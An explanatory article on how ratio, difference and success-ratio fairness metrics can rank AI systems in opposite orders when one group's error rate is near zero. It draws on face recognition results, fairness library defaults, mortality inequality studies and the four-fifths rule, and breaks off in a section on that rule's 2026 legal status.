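# How Ratios and Relative Gaps Can Mislead Fairness Comparisons When One Group's Error Is Near Zero

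## Error rates, differences, ratios and relative gaps

Fairness testing checks whether an AI system works about as well for one group of people as for another. The groups are usually demographic (sex, race, age, or combinations such as Black women). Testers usually compare error rates, the percentage of each group's cases that the system gets wrong, and summarize the gap between groups as a single number. There are several ways to calculate that number, and two of the most common can lead to opposite conclusions about which of two systems is fairer.

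### Why testers count errors group by group

An overall error rate mostly describes the majority. Suppose a system fails 0.1% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 1.0% of the time for the other tenth. The overall rate is 0.19%, which doesn't show that the smaller group's error rate is ten times the larger group's.

Fairness testers calculate ordinary performance measures separately for each group in the data. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide to an open-source Python library for fairness testing, calls these "disaggregated metrics" and bases its assessment on them. The guide focuses mainly on two harms. Allocation harm happens when a system unfairly withholds something, such as a job or a loan. Quality-of-service harm happens when a system works much better for some people than for others, as speech-to-text and face recognition software may do across ethnic groups.

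Machine learning models in clinical use often perform systematically differently across patient groups, according to *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that the usual analysis can find a gap only if someone recorded the attribute that separates the groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) examines how group-by-group results can mislead. For example, groups differ in their exposure to social conditions that affect health, so their mix of patients also differs, and sometimes that mix directly accounts for the performance gap. Unequal error rates are a reason to investigate, but they don't establish the cause.

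### Base metrics and meta-metrics

A single-number fairness score depends on two choices, a base metric and a meta-metric. The base metric is the quantity the tester computes for each group, such as the error rate or the false positive rate, which is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags. The meta-metric is the formula that turns the groups' base metrics into one disparity number. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) introduced the term for formulas that were already in use. Developers choosing among hundreds of candidate models need such a summary because they can't compare every model's group results by eye. The number of pairwise comparisons also grows quickly with the number of groups, and ten groups already make 45 pairs.

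The choice of base metric alone can substantially change the measured gap between groups. Hutiri, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *As Biased as You Measure*, tested a speaker verification system, which decides from a voice recording whether speakers are who they claim to be. They used two standard base metrics, the equal error rate and a detection cost. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, while the detection cost weights the two errors. German women had 3.8 times the equal error rate of Australian women but only 1.7 times the detection cost. Indian men did better than average on the equal error rate but worse on the detection cost.

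In *Beyond Base Metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) trained seven ordinary classifiers on a standard income dataset and measured each one's true positive rate (the share of actual positives it gets right) for ten subgroups by sex and race. They then ranked the classifiers by several meta-metrics, which are formulas for summarizing disparity across groups. Each classifier ranked as the fairest under at least one meta-metric. Monnier and colleagues think the problem arises with three or more groups, and write that with only two, the choice between a difference and a ratio has "modest consequences". That seems to understate the effect of the choice, because a difference and a ratio can rank classifiers in opposite orders even with two groups.

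### The measures

Call the best-served group's error rate b and the worst-served group's error rate w. The best-served group is often the majority, but it need not be. These are the measures:

- The absolute difference, d = w − b, in percentage points. Zero means equality.
- The max-to-min ratio, R = w/b. One means equality, and there is no upper limit. If b is exactly zero, R has no value.
- The relative gap over the best-served group's rate, (w − b)/b, which equals R − 1.
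- The relative gap over the worst-served group's rate, (w − b)/w, which equals 1 − 1/R.
- The success ratio, (1 − w)/(1 − b) with the rates as fractions: the lower group success rate over the higher. One means equality, and it cannot go above one.
- The worst-group error, which is just w, with no comparison at all.

The two relative gaps are easy to confuse because people use the same words for both. The gap divided by b starts at 0 and has no upper limit, since R has none. The gap divided by w also starts at 0 but can't exceed 1, which it reaches only when the best-served group has no errors and the other group has some. When w is twice b, the gap is 100% of b and 50% of w. The same result can be described as "twice as many" or "100% more" errors for the worse-served group, or "half as many" for the best-served group.

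The ambiguity gets worse for larger gaps. "A relative gap of 90%" might mean that one group's error rate is 1.9 times or ten times the other's, and readers can't tell which unless the writer names the denominator.

The two relative gaps, R − 1 and 1 − 1/R, both rise whenever R rises, so they always rank systems in the same order as R itself. Switching among the three only changes how alarming the number looks. The absolute difference can rank the same systems differently because it depends on how high the two error rates are as well as on their ratio.

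With three or more groups, b and w are the lowest and highest rates, so comparing them ignores the rates in between. Monnier and colleagues illustrate this with four invented sets of group results, each with a lowest value of 0.1 and a highest of 0.9. In one set, a single group is far from three identical ones, while in another the groups are spread out and all different. The largest pairwise difference is the same for all four sets. The max-to-min ratio would be too, because it uses the same two numbers.

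### Three systems, two opposite rankings

The following three systems are invented. Each serves two groups.

| System | Best-served group's error rate (b) | Worst-served group's error rate (w) | Difference (d), points | Ratio (R) | Relative gap over b | Relative gap over w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 | 10 | 900% | 90% |
| B | 30% | 36% | 6 | 1.2 | 20% | 17% |
| C | 4% | 8% | 4 | 2 | 100% | 50% |

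Ranked by ratio, B is the fairest system, followed by C, and A is by far the least fair. Ranking by difference reverses the order to A, C, B, even though every figure in the table is correct.

Out of every 1,000 people in each group, A fails 1 in the best-served group and 10 in the worst-served, B fails 300 and 360, and C fails 40 and 80. A's worst-served group has a lower error rate than the best-served group of either other system, so no group has a reason, on error rates, to prefer B. A buyer who goes by the ratio alone will still pick B. Ranking by worst-group error puts A first (1%), C second (8%) and B last (36%), which is the same order the difference gives.

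The difference still isn't a safe default. A has a gap of 0.9 points, but so do error rates of 50.0% and 50.9%, which most people would regard as a very different situation. Neither the difference nor the ratio alone determines the two error rates, but together they do, as long as the rates are unequal: b = d/(R − 1) and w = R × b. For C, b = 4%/(2 − 1) = 4% and w = 2 × 4% = 8%.

The reversal also appears in measurements of real systems. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) uses the published true positive rates of five face recognition algorithms to compare women with men within each of four racial groups. Among White faces, algorithm 1 had error rates of 23.3% for women and 13.8% for men, and algorithm 5 was clearly better for both, at 4.2% and 1.2%. Algorithm 5 had the smallest difference of the five (3.0 points)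 but the largest ratio (3.46), while algorithm 1 had the largest difference (9.6 points) and the smallest ratio (1.69). But the two measures sometimes agree, and among Indian faces the same three algorithms took the first three places in the same order by both.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose measuring bias by the number of test samples that a standard statistical test would need to detect the gap. A system that needs more samples counts as less biased. With their settings, the formula gives about 1,050 samples for B, 910 for A and 590 for C. This produces a third ranking, in which C is the least fair, although it was in the middle by both the ratio and the difference.

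Hutiri and colleagues describe a case that favours ratios. They set their speaker verification system to a strict threshold, with an average false positive rate of 0.1%, and scored its bias across groups defined by gender and nationality in two ways. A score based on differences was about 0.99, on a scale where 1 is the least biased. A score based on ratios was about 0.65, on a scale where 0 means no bias and there is no maximum. They judged the ratio-based result to be right, and recommend ratios when error rates are small. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) would prefer ratios everywhere unless there is a specific reason against them in a given application. The ranking of A, B and C shows that a ratio can favour a system that is worse for everyone, but it doesn't prove that ratios are useless.

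### Where software computes these ratios

Much of this arithmetic happens inside software packages, where the choice of formula is easy to miss. For example, Fairlearn's central tool, `MetricFrame`, takes a base metric and a list of group labels and returns the metric for each group. Users can then call `group_max()`, `difference()` or `ratio()`.

By default, Fairlearn's `ratio()` divides the lowest group value by the highest, so it never exceeds 1. (The other setting compares each group with the overall rate.) For error rates, the default is the inverse of the max-to-min ratio. It is 0.1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.83 for B, and higher is fairer. Anyone comparing a Fairlearn ratio with a published "ten times as many errors" has to invert one of them first.

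Fairlearn also has ready-made functions that return a single number. Its guide *Defining custom fairness metrics* explains that automatic tuning software generally needs one number to optimise. For the plain error rate, these functions give the worst-group value, the difference and the ratio. For the false positive and false negative rates, they give only the difference and the ratio, though a user can get the worst-group value from `MetricFrame` in a line or two of code. A tuner set only to bring the error-rate ratio as close to 1 as possible would choose B over A and C. The guide says that reporting the worst group's performance is also meaningful when the goal is a minimum quality of service for all groups.

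Some Fairlearn functions combine several ratios. `equalized_odds_ratio()` computes one ratio for true positive rates and another for false positive rates, and by default returns the smaller. In the guide's example, which has 18 records in three groups, the function returns 0.0, the worst possible score, because one group has no false positives. That group contains only one record that could have been a false positive.

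Other packages set up the division differently:

- IBM's AI Fairness 360 has both an `error_rate_difference` and an `error_rate_ratio`. In AIF360 the user names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and the ratio is the unprivileged group's rate over the privileged group's, so it falls below 1 when the unprivileged group is the better served.
- TorchMetrics, a library of performance measures, reports a ratio between the lowest and highest group for two quantities, how often the system gives a positive answer and how often it correctly identifies a positive case, according to Lightning AI's *Group Fairness*.
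- Aequitas, an auditing toolkit, divides each group's rate by that of a reference group. The example in Aequitas' *Understanding Output* counts anything from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair, in line with the four-fifths rule from US employment law.

The Aequitas page also gives an example in which the false positive rate is 95% for Black people and 90% for White people. The ratio is 1.06, well inside the fair range, even though in both groups the system flags at least 90% of the people it should not flag.

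## How a near-zero error rate inflates a ratio

A small gap between two groups can give a huge ratio when the best-served group's error rate is close to zero. This comes from the arithmetic, not from chance, so it would happen even if testers knew each group's true error rate exactly.

### The same gap over a smaller and smaller rate

The worst-served group's rate is the best-served group's rate plus the difference, w = b + d. Dividing both sides by b gives

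R = 1 + d/b.

If d stays at 0.9 percentage points, which is system A's gap, the ratio depends only on b:

| Best-served group's error rate (b) | Worst-served group's error rate (w) | Ratio (R) | Relative gap over w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.9% | 1.03 | 3% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 1.18 | 15% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.91% | 91 | 99% |

In every row the system fails nine more people per 1,000 in the worst-served group than in the best-served group. Both groups' error rates fall from each row to the next, so the last row is the best for everyone, yet it has by far the worst ratio. Between the last two rows, the ratio grows ninefold, while the relative gap over w, which can't exceed 100%, rises only from 90% to 99%.

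Economists call this the low base effect when it appears in growth figures, where a small absolute change from a low starting figure becomes a large percentage. It also occurs in medicine. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues note that summaries of medical research for the public sometimes give the ratio of diagnoses between two groups without either group's rate, which readers need to judge the finding.

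*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of fair learning, uses the same formula to support ratios, arguing that a difference hides disproportionate harm when errors are rare. The formula alone doesn't determine whether a tenfold ratio at these rates is an important finding or an artefact.

### How sensitive the ratio is to the lower rate

The sensitivity of R to the best-served group's rate, with w unchanged, is the derivative

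dR/db = −w/b².

Because b is squared, the sensitivity grows quickly as b approaches zero. It is −0.04 per percentage point for system B, −0.5 for C and −100 for A. If A's best-served rate fell from 0.10% to 0.09%, its ratio would rise from 10 to 11.1. The same 0.01-point fall in B's best-served rate would raise B's ratio by 0.0004.

Suppose the developer of system A halves the best-served group's error rate from 0.1% to 0.05% and changes nothing else. Out of every 10,000 people in each group, the system now fails 5 instead of 10 in the best-served group and still fails 100 in the worst-served group. The ratio doubles from 10 to 20, although neither group is worse off. The difference also grows, but only from 0.90 to 0.95 percentage points, and the worst-group error stays at 1.0%.

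Halving b doubles any system's ratio. For B, that would mean cutting the best-served group's error rate from 30% to 15%, or 300 fewer failures per 2,000 people. For A, it would mean only one fewer failure per 2,000.

The ratio is less sensitive to the worst-served group's rate. Its derivative with respect to that rate is 1/b, which is 10 per percentage point for A. A small change in A's best-served rate therefore moves the ratio ten times as much as an equal change in its worst-served rate. In general this factor equals R, so the more unequal a system already is by this measure, the more its score depends on the group with the lowest error rate.

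A ratio can therefore rise while both groups gain. If the best-served group's error rate falls to a fifth of its old value and the worst-served group's falls to half, the ratio grows by a factor of 2.5. System A's rates would go from 0.1% and 1.0% to 0.02% and 0.5%, so its difference would fall from 0.9 to 0.48 percentage points while its ratio would rise from 10 to 25. Than treats cases like this as an argument against the difference, since the falling difference hides a widening proportional gap. That is a fair description, but the worst-served group's error rate has also halved.

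### Why the ratio has no settled value near zero

Developers hope each new version of a system brings every group's error rate closer to zero. If two groups' rates approach zero, the difference between them must too, because it can never exceed the larger rate, w. The ratio of the larger rate to the smaller can end up anywhere from 1 upwards, depending on how fast each rate falls.

System C has error rates of 4% and 8% for its two groups. In three hypothetical scenarios for improving it, both groups' error rates fall with every release.

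| Change with each release | b and w after three releases | Ratio after three releases | Ratio after ten releases | Where the ratio is heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates halve | 0.5% and 1.0% | 2 | 2 | Stays at 2 |
| b halves, the difference shrinks to a quarter | 0.5% and 0.56% | 1.13 | 1.001 | 1 |
| w halves, b shrinks to a quarter | 0.06% and 1.0% | 16 | 2,048 | Grows without limit |

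After ten releases, the worst-served group's error rate is below 0.008% on every path, or fewer than 8 failures per 100,000 people, but the ratio could still be 1.001, 2 or 2,048. On a graph of w against b, all points with the same ratio lie on a straight line through the origin. These lines all meet where both rates are zero, so any ratio can occur no matter how close the rates are to zero. The ratio therefore has no limit at that point.

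Than gives an example in which the ratio grows with the amount of training data. Suppose one group's error rate falls as 1/n and the other's as 1/n², where n is the number of training examples. The ratio of the first rate to the second is then n. With 100 examples, the rates are 1% and 0.01%, and the ratio is 100. With 10,000 examples, the ratio is 10,000, although the larger rate is only 0.01%. Than, who prefers ratios, calls this a "pathology" of ratio-based measures and treats it as a reason to set a minimum value for the denominator.

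The floor replaces b with the larger of b and a chosen threshold c. With c = 0.5%, A scores 2, the same as C, and halving the error rate of A's best-served group no longer changes the score. However, someone has to choose c, and the choice can determine the ranking. With c = 0.1%, A still scores 10 and looks far worse than B and C. With c = 1%, A scores 1, which normally means equal error rates, even though one group's error rate is ten times the other's.

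### Measuring bias by the number of samples needed to detect it

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues require any measure of bias to be stable when error rates are near zero. They argue that researchers have largely overlooked this requirement, and that it matters more as systems approach zero error. Their own measure, which meets the requirement, is the number of test samples needed to detect a gap, where a larger number means less bias.

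They use a standard approximation for the sample size of a chi-squared test, a common test of whether two groups' rates differ. The number of samples per group is

N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √w − arcsin √b)]²,

with the rates as fractions and the angles in radians. The two z values are constants from the normal distribution. One depends on how much risk of a false alarm the tester accepts, and the other on how reliably the test should detect a real gap. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues choose 95% confidence and 90% power (the probability of detecting a gap of the given size), and their published sample sizes correspond to a sum of about 2.93. The formula then simplifies to roughly 4.28 divided by the square of the arcsine gap.

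For the three running examples:

| System | arcsin √b | arcsin √w | Gap | Samples per group (N) | Ratio (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1% and 1.0%) | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.069 | about 910 | 10 |
| B (30% and 36%) | 0.580 | 0.644 | 0.064 | about 1,050 | 1.2 |
| C (4% and 8%) | 0.201 | 0.287 | 0.085 | about 590 | 2 |

A and B come out almost level, although A's ratio is more than eight times B's and B's difference is nearly seven times A's.

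This happens because arcsin √x is nearly equal to √x for small rates, so the formula in effect compares the square roots of the two error rates. That makes it a compromise between the difference and the ratio, as examples from Ivrissimtzis and colleagues show. When the difference stays at 10 points, the gap becomes easier to detect as the rates fall, and the test needs 319 samples for 20% against 30%, 213 for 10% against 20%, and 42 for 0% against 10%. When the ratio stays at 2, the gap becomes harder to detect as the rates fall, and the test needs 88 samples for 20% against 40%, 213 for 10% against 20%, and 463 for 5% against 10%.

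The ratio between error rates of 10% and 0% is undefined, but the sample size N can still be calculated. Halving system A's error rate for its best-served group doubles the ratio and lowers N from about 910 to about 710. Eliminating that group's errors would lower N only to about 430. As system C's ratio climbs from 2 to 2,048, N rises from about 590 to about 57,000, so by this measure the bias shrinks greatly.

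Ivrissimtzis and colleagues argue that as error rates approach zero, any reasonable test needs a sample that grows without limit, no matter how many groups it compares. Suppose every group's error rate is below 1/n². A sample of n cases then contains no errors with probability at least (1 − 1/n²)ⁿ, which gets closer to 1 as n grows. For n = 100 and error rates below 0.01%, this probability is at least 99%. A test can't find a difference between groups in a sample without errors, so it needs more than n cases.

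They also conjecture that their measure matches how people perceive bias better than the difference does, and they propose experiments to test this. They illustrate the idea with grids of 900 dots in which black dots are errors. A grid with no black dots is easy to tell from one with 1% black dots, but grids with 49% and 50% look alike. The formula gives about 430 samples for the first pair and about 43,000 for the second, while the difference is one percentage point for both.

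### Five face recognition algorithms in three orders

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues took the results for their five face recognition algorithms from Wu and Bowyer (2023), *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* Wu and Bowyer tested the algorithms on eight groups defined by race and sex. For each group, they picked 90 people with five relatively poor-quality images each, after screening the wider collection for head pose, brightness and image quality. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly accepted one in 100,000 image pairs showing different people, then measured the share of same-person pairs it accepted. One minus that share is the false non-match rate, the share of same-person pairs it wrongly rejected.

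These are the results for White women and men. Algorithms 1 and 2 use a training method called MagFace, and the other three use ArcFace. Algorithms 1 and 4 use the smaller of two network sizes. Algorithms 4 and 5 were trained on a different set of face images from the first three.

| Algorithm | Women's error rate | Men's error rate | Difference, points | Ratio | Samples per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
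| 1 | 23.33% | 13.78% | 9.56 | 1.69 | 279 |
| 2 | 10.56% | 3.44% | 7.11 | 3.07 | 205 |
| 3 | 9.89% | 2.89% | 7.00 | 3.42 | 193 |
| 4 | 7.33% | 4.22% | 3.11 | 1.74 | 946 |
| 5 | 4.22% | 1.22% | 3.00 | 3.46 | 462 |

Ranking from fairest to least fair by difference gives the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the same as the order of accuracy. Ranking by ratio gives 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, and ranking by sample size gives 4, 5, 1, 2, 3.

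Algorithms 4 and 5 are a real example of R = 1 + d/b. They share a training method and training set but differ in network size. The larger network lowered the error rate by 3.11 points for women and 3.00 points for men, so the difference hardly changed. But men's error rate fell from 4.22% to 1.22%, and the ratio doubled from 1.74 to 3.46. Algorithm 5 also ranks as more biased by sample size, because the test needs about half as many samples to detect its gap.

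Wu and Bowyer report gaps between the sexes as differences in error rate. Averaged over the five algorithms, the difference is 11.6 points for Asian faces and 6.0 for White faces, so the gap looks nearly twice as large for Asian faces. However, the average ratio of the two sexes' error rates is 2.7 for both groups. Error rates are lower for White faces, so a smaller difference gives the same ratio.

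Among Black faces, the error rates for women and men differ by 0.33 percentage points under both algorithm 4 and algorithm 5. The ratios are 1.05 and 1.17, and the sample sizes are about 89,000 and 33,000. The gaps are tiny by all of these measures. Ranking the algorithms by them is little help in choosing between the two, especially since algorithm 5's error rate is about a third of algorithm 4's for both sexes.

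The ratios also depend on small numbers of errors. Ninety people with five images each make 900 same-person pairs per group, so algorithm 5's rate of 1.22% for White men comes from 11 rejected pairs. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues take the measured rates as given and deliberately leave the uncertainty from such small counts out of their measure.

### Limits of the sample-size measure

A worse system can still rank as fairer by sample size, N. Among White faces, algorithm 1 ranks above algorithms 2 and 3 even though its error rates are much higher for both sexes. B also ranks slightly above A. Like the difference and the ratio, N compares groups and doesn't measure how well the system works overall.

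Changing the confidence or the power multiplies every N by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. At 80% power, A, B and C would need about 660, 760 and 420 samples. But an N of 910 has no meaning without the settings, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use the measure only to rank systems.

Doubling the arcsine gap gives Cohen's h, a standard statistic with no settings. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) used it in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* to measure fairness in pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars. With about 195,000 pedestrians, even trivial gaps are statistically significant, so they wanted a measure of size that doesn't depend on the number of cases. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a pedestrian's right eye raised one detector's miss rate by 4.9 points and another's by 2.2. Cohen's h was 0.10 for both because it counts a gap as larger when the rates are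 nearer zero, and the second detector missed 6% of pedestrians overall while the first missed 34%.

Ranking by h gives the same order as ranking by N, with a high h corresponding to a low N. Like N, h works for every pair of rates from 0 to 1, which *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) also cites as an advantage over measures of relative change. The values for A, B and C are 0.14, 0.13 and 0.17, all below the conventional mark of 0.2 for a "small" effect. An auditor who applied that convention would therefore dismiss both A's tenfold ratio and B's 60 extra failures per 1,000 people. Arcsine-transformed rates also have no intuitive meaning, a drawback listed in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*. N is easier to explain. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues describe it as how much an algorithm can be used before its bias becomes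 statistically detectable.

The most serious limit is that the ranking depends on the statistical test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues expect that a different test would give different rankings, and A and B are so close that using a different approximation swaps them. *Approximations to Power When Comparing Two Small Independent Proportions* (Vorburger and Munoz, 2009) compares the arcsine formula and a common chi-squared formula with Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities without approximating. For rates of 0.1% and 2% and 300 samples per group, the arcsine formula gives a power of 86%, while the exact figure is 62%. Because the formula overestimates the power to detect gaps between small rates, it gives too small a required sample size and makes systems with few errors look more biased than they should.

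Their chi-squared formula, with the same confidence and power, gives about 1,155 samples for A, 1,050 for B and 600 for C, so A is now the fairest and B is second. Their tables also include A's exact pair of rates, 0.1% and 1.0%. With 750 samples per group, the exact test has a 68% chance of detecting that gap, while the arcsine formula predicts about 84%. Versions of both formulas that correct for small counts come much closer to the exact results, at least with 300 or more samples per group.

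Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also note that they derived the formula only for two groups of equal sample size, and that they don't propose a function that turns N into a bias score, although 1/N would be an obvious candidate. Stability near zero has a drawback that they don't discuss. Any bias measure that approaches zero as error rates do will score a nearly perfect system as nearly fair, even if almost all of its remaining errors fall on one group. That seems reasonable for a system that handles a few thousand cases, but with 100 million cases in the worst-served group, an error rate of 0.008% still means 8,000 failures.

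## Why counting errors and counting successes give different ratios

A system that is wrong for 1% of a group is right for the other 99%, so either rate can be calculated from the other. But testers who compare groups by the ratio of their error rates can reach a different conclusion about which system is fairer than testers who use the ratio of their success rates.

### The same results counted both ways

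The success ratio, the lower success rate over the higher, comes out like this for the three invented systems:

| System | Error rates | Success rates | Error ratio (R) | Success ratio | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% and 1.0% | 99.9% and 99.0% | 10 | 0.991 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% and 36% | 70% and 64% | 1.2 | 0.914 | 6 |
| C | 4% and 8% | 96% and 92% | 2 | 0.958 | 4 |

A is by far the least fair of the three by the error ratio, but it is the fairest by the success ratio, with C second and B last. The absolute difference is the same whether we count errors or successes, because 99.9% and 99.0% are as far apart as 0.1% and 1.0%.

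The reversal comes from the denominators. The error ratio is 1 + d/b, and the success ratio is

(1 − w)/(1 − b) = 1 − d/(1 − b).

Both ratios depend on the absolute difference between the groups, d, but the error ratio divides it by the best-served group's error rate, b, and the success ratio divides it by that group's success rate, 1 − b. For system A, those rates are 0.1% and 99.9%, almost a thousandfold apart. When errors are rare, 1 − b is nearly 1, so the success ratio is roughly 1 − d. This is why it ranks systems A, C and B in the same order as the absolute difference does.

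The problem with small denominators affects whichever outcome is rare, and sometimes that is success. Suppose a scholarship accepts 1% of applicants from one group and 0.1% from another. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.1, a large gap, while the ratio of rejection rates is 1.009.

The odds ratio gives the same comparison whether a tester counts errors or successes. A group's odds of an error are its error rate divided by its success rate, and the odds ratio divides the worst-served group's odds by the best-served group's. Counting successes instead gives the reciprocal. The odds ratios are 10.1 for A, 1.3 for B and 2.1 for C, which is the same ranking that the error ratio gives. The two ratios are always close when errors are rare. The sample-size measure that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose also doesn't depend on whether errors or successes are counted. A measure with this property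 can still agree with only one of the two rankings.

### Two score curves and a moving cut-off

The two ratios can also move in opposite directions when the groups stay the same and only the pass mark changes. Suppose two groups take a test, and scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. The lower-scoring group's average is half a standard deviation below the other's.

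| Higher-scoring group fails | Lower-scoring group fails | Failure ratio | Pass ratio | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91.0% | 1.1 | 0.45 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 69.1% | 1.4 | 0.62 | 19.1 |
| 20% | 36.6% | 1.8 | 0.79 | 16.6 |
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 7.6 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 0.98 | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 | 0.996 | 0.4 |

As the pass mark falls, the failure ratio rises and the pass ratio approaches 1. Someone comparing failure ratios would therefore conclude that the easier test is less fair, while someone comparing pass ratios would conclude that it is fairer.

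When the pass mark is lowered from the 20% row to the 1% row, failures drop by 95% in the higher-scoring group but by only 91% in the lower-scoring group, because more of its members are still below the new mark. Passes grow by 52% in the lower-scoring group but by only 24% in the higher-scoring group, which had fewer failing members who could start to pass. Many AI systems also compare a score with a threshold, so a developer can change both the failure ratio and the pass ratio in this way by moving the threshold, without retraining the system.

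The difference also changes with the pass mark. It is small when almost everyone fails, peaks at 19.7 points when the pass mark lies midway between the two groups' averages, and shrinks again when almost everyone passes.

System A's tenfold ratio still reflects a real gap between its groups. In the last row, where the higher-scoring group fails as rarely as A's best-served group, a gap of half a standard deviation produces a ratio of 4.8, about half of A's. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the error rates imply an underlying gap of about 0.76 standard deviations for A, 0.17 for B and 0.35 for C. On this model, A has the widest gap, even though both its groups are better served than any group using B or C.

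### Scanlan's pattern and the evidence from death rates

James Scanlan, an American lawyer who has written about the statistics of inequality since the 1980s, has written at length about this pattern, often in health. Scanlan claims that as an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, while the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink. If so, a widening ratio of death rates may show only that death has become rarer. Scanlan makes the same point about loans and school discipline. When lenders relax their criteria, rejections become rarer and the ratio between two groups' rejection rates tends to grow, so a regulator who watches that ratio may see a growing disparity because lenders did what the regulator wanted. Scanlan prefers the backward calculation above, which estimates the gap between two assumed bell curves from a pair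 of rates.

European death rates broadly fit the pattern. *Widening socioeconomic inequalities in mortality in six Western European countries* (Mackenbach et al., 2003) compared the early 1980s with the early 1990s. The ratio of death rates between lower and higher socioeconomic groups rose in all six countries, while the absolute gap was fairly stable except in Finland, where it grew. *Changes in mortality inequalities over two decades* (Mackenbach et al., 2016) covered more of Europe, from roughly 1990 to 2010. Ratios rose almost everywhere, because deaths usually fell by a smaller percentage in the lower groups, but absolute gaps often narrowed, by up to 35%, especially among men.

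The ratio of two groups' death rates can rise while the gap between them shrinks. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 people in a better-off group die each year, and 2,000 in a worse-off group. Deaths then fall by 30% in the better-off group and by 20% in the worse-off group, to 700 and 1,600. The ratio of death rates rises from 2 to 2.3, and the gap shrinks from 1,000 deaths to 900. The ratio of survival rates barely changes, from 0.990 to 0.991.

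The evidence supports the claim that ratios tend to rise as rates fall, but critics of Scanlan's reading object to treating this as more than a tendency. Mathematically, a ratio doesn't have to rise when rates fall. If both groups' death rates halve, the ratio stays the same. In the 2003 study, deaths from heart and circulatory disease fell proportionally faster among the better-off in most countries, but the Italian data, which came from Turin, showed the reverse.

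In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) tested whether the size of an inequality depends on the overall level of the outcome. They compared richer and poorer households in 43 developing countries on child deaths, immunisation and care during pregnancy and birth. The size of the inequality did vary with the overall level, as Scanlan would expect, but some countries had both low child mortality and low relative inequality. They concluded that relative and absolute measures are both usable if the analyst takes the overall level into account. That seems right. A ratio that rises while outcomes improve overall is weak evidence that a gap has worsened, but the gap may still have worsened.

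The bell curves are also an assumption. Outcomes such as death have no observed score, and even for a real test the result depends on the extreme tails, where data are scarcest. Logistic curves look much like bell curves but have heavier tails. With the same gap of half a standard deviation, they give a failure ratio of 1.9 when 20% of the higher-scoring group fails and 2.4 when 1% fails. As failure becomes rarer still, the ratio stays below 2.5, whereas with bell curves it grows without limit. The shape of the tails therefore determines how much of a large ratio can be explained by rarity, and an analyst looking at error rates of 0.1% usually knows little about that shape.

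*Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk and colleagues, 2005), a report for the US National Center for Health Statistics, recommends counting adverse events when comparing disparities across different health indicators. A shared convention stops two agencies from reaching opposite conclusions from the same data, but it gives no reason to think that counting adverse events is more correct.

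### The four-fifths rule

The best-known ratio test in American law counts successes. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which cover hiring tests, promotions and similar decisions. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must normally show that it is a valid way to choose people for the job.

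Since no selection rate can exceed 100%, the rule can't flag any procedure that passes at least 80% of every group. Suppose a safety test fails 1 in 1,000 applicants from one group and 200 in 1,000 from another. The failure ratio is 200, but the pass ratio is 0.80/0.999, or 0.801, so the test clears the threshold. Systems A, B and C also clear it. If an auditor applied the same 80% threshold to error rates, dividing the lower by the higher, only B would pass.

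When few people are selected, the rule has the opposite problem and can flag small gaps. Selection rates of 1.0% and 0.7% give a ratio of 0.7, which is below the threshold, even though the gap is three people per 1,000.

The guidelines allow exceptions to the 80% figure. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has disproportionately discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies gave the example of an employer who hires three of 20 male applicants and one of 10 female applicants. The rates are 15% and 10% and the ratio is 0.67, but the agencies regarded four hires as too few to support a finding of adverse impact. Hiring one more woman would have raised the ratio above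 1.

Machine learning researchers often drop these qualifications and treat a ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* says this practice is wrong in many scenarios and that the rule is not valid outside US federal employment law. Even under that law, a violation is only preliminary evidence, and a court would still look at the details of the case. The warning is fair, although the rule's arithmetic is the same in any field.

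### The rule's legal status in late 2026

The federal government has been dismantling the rule since 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop enforcing civil rights law on the theory of disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on one group, intentionally or not.

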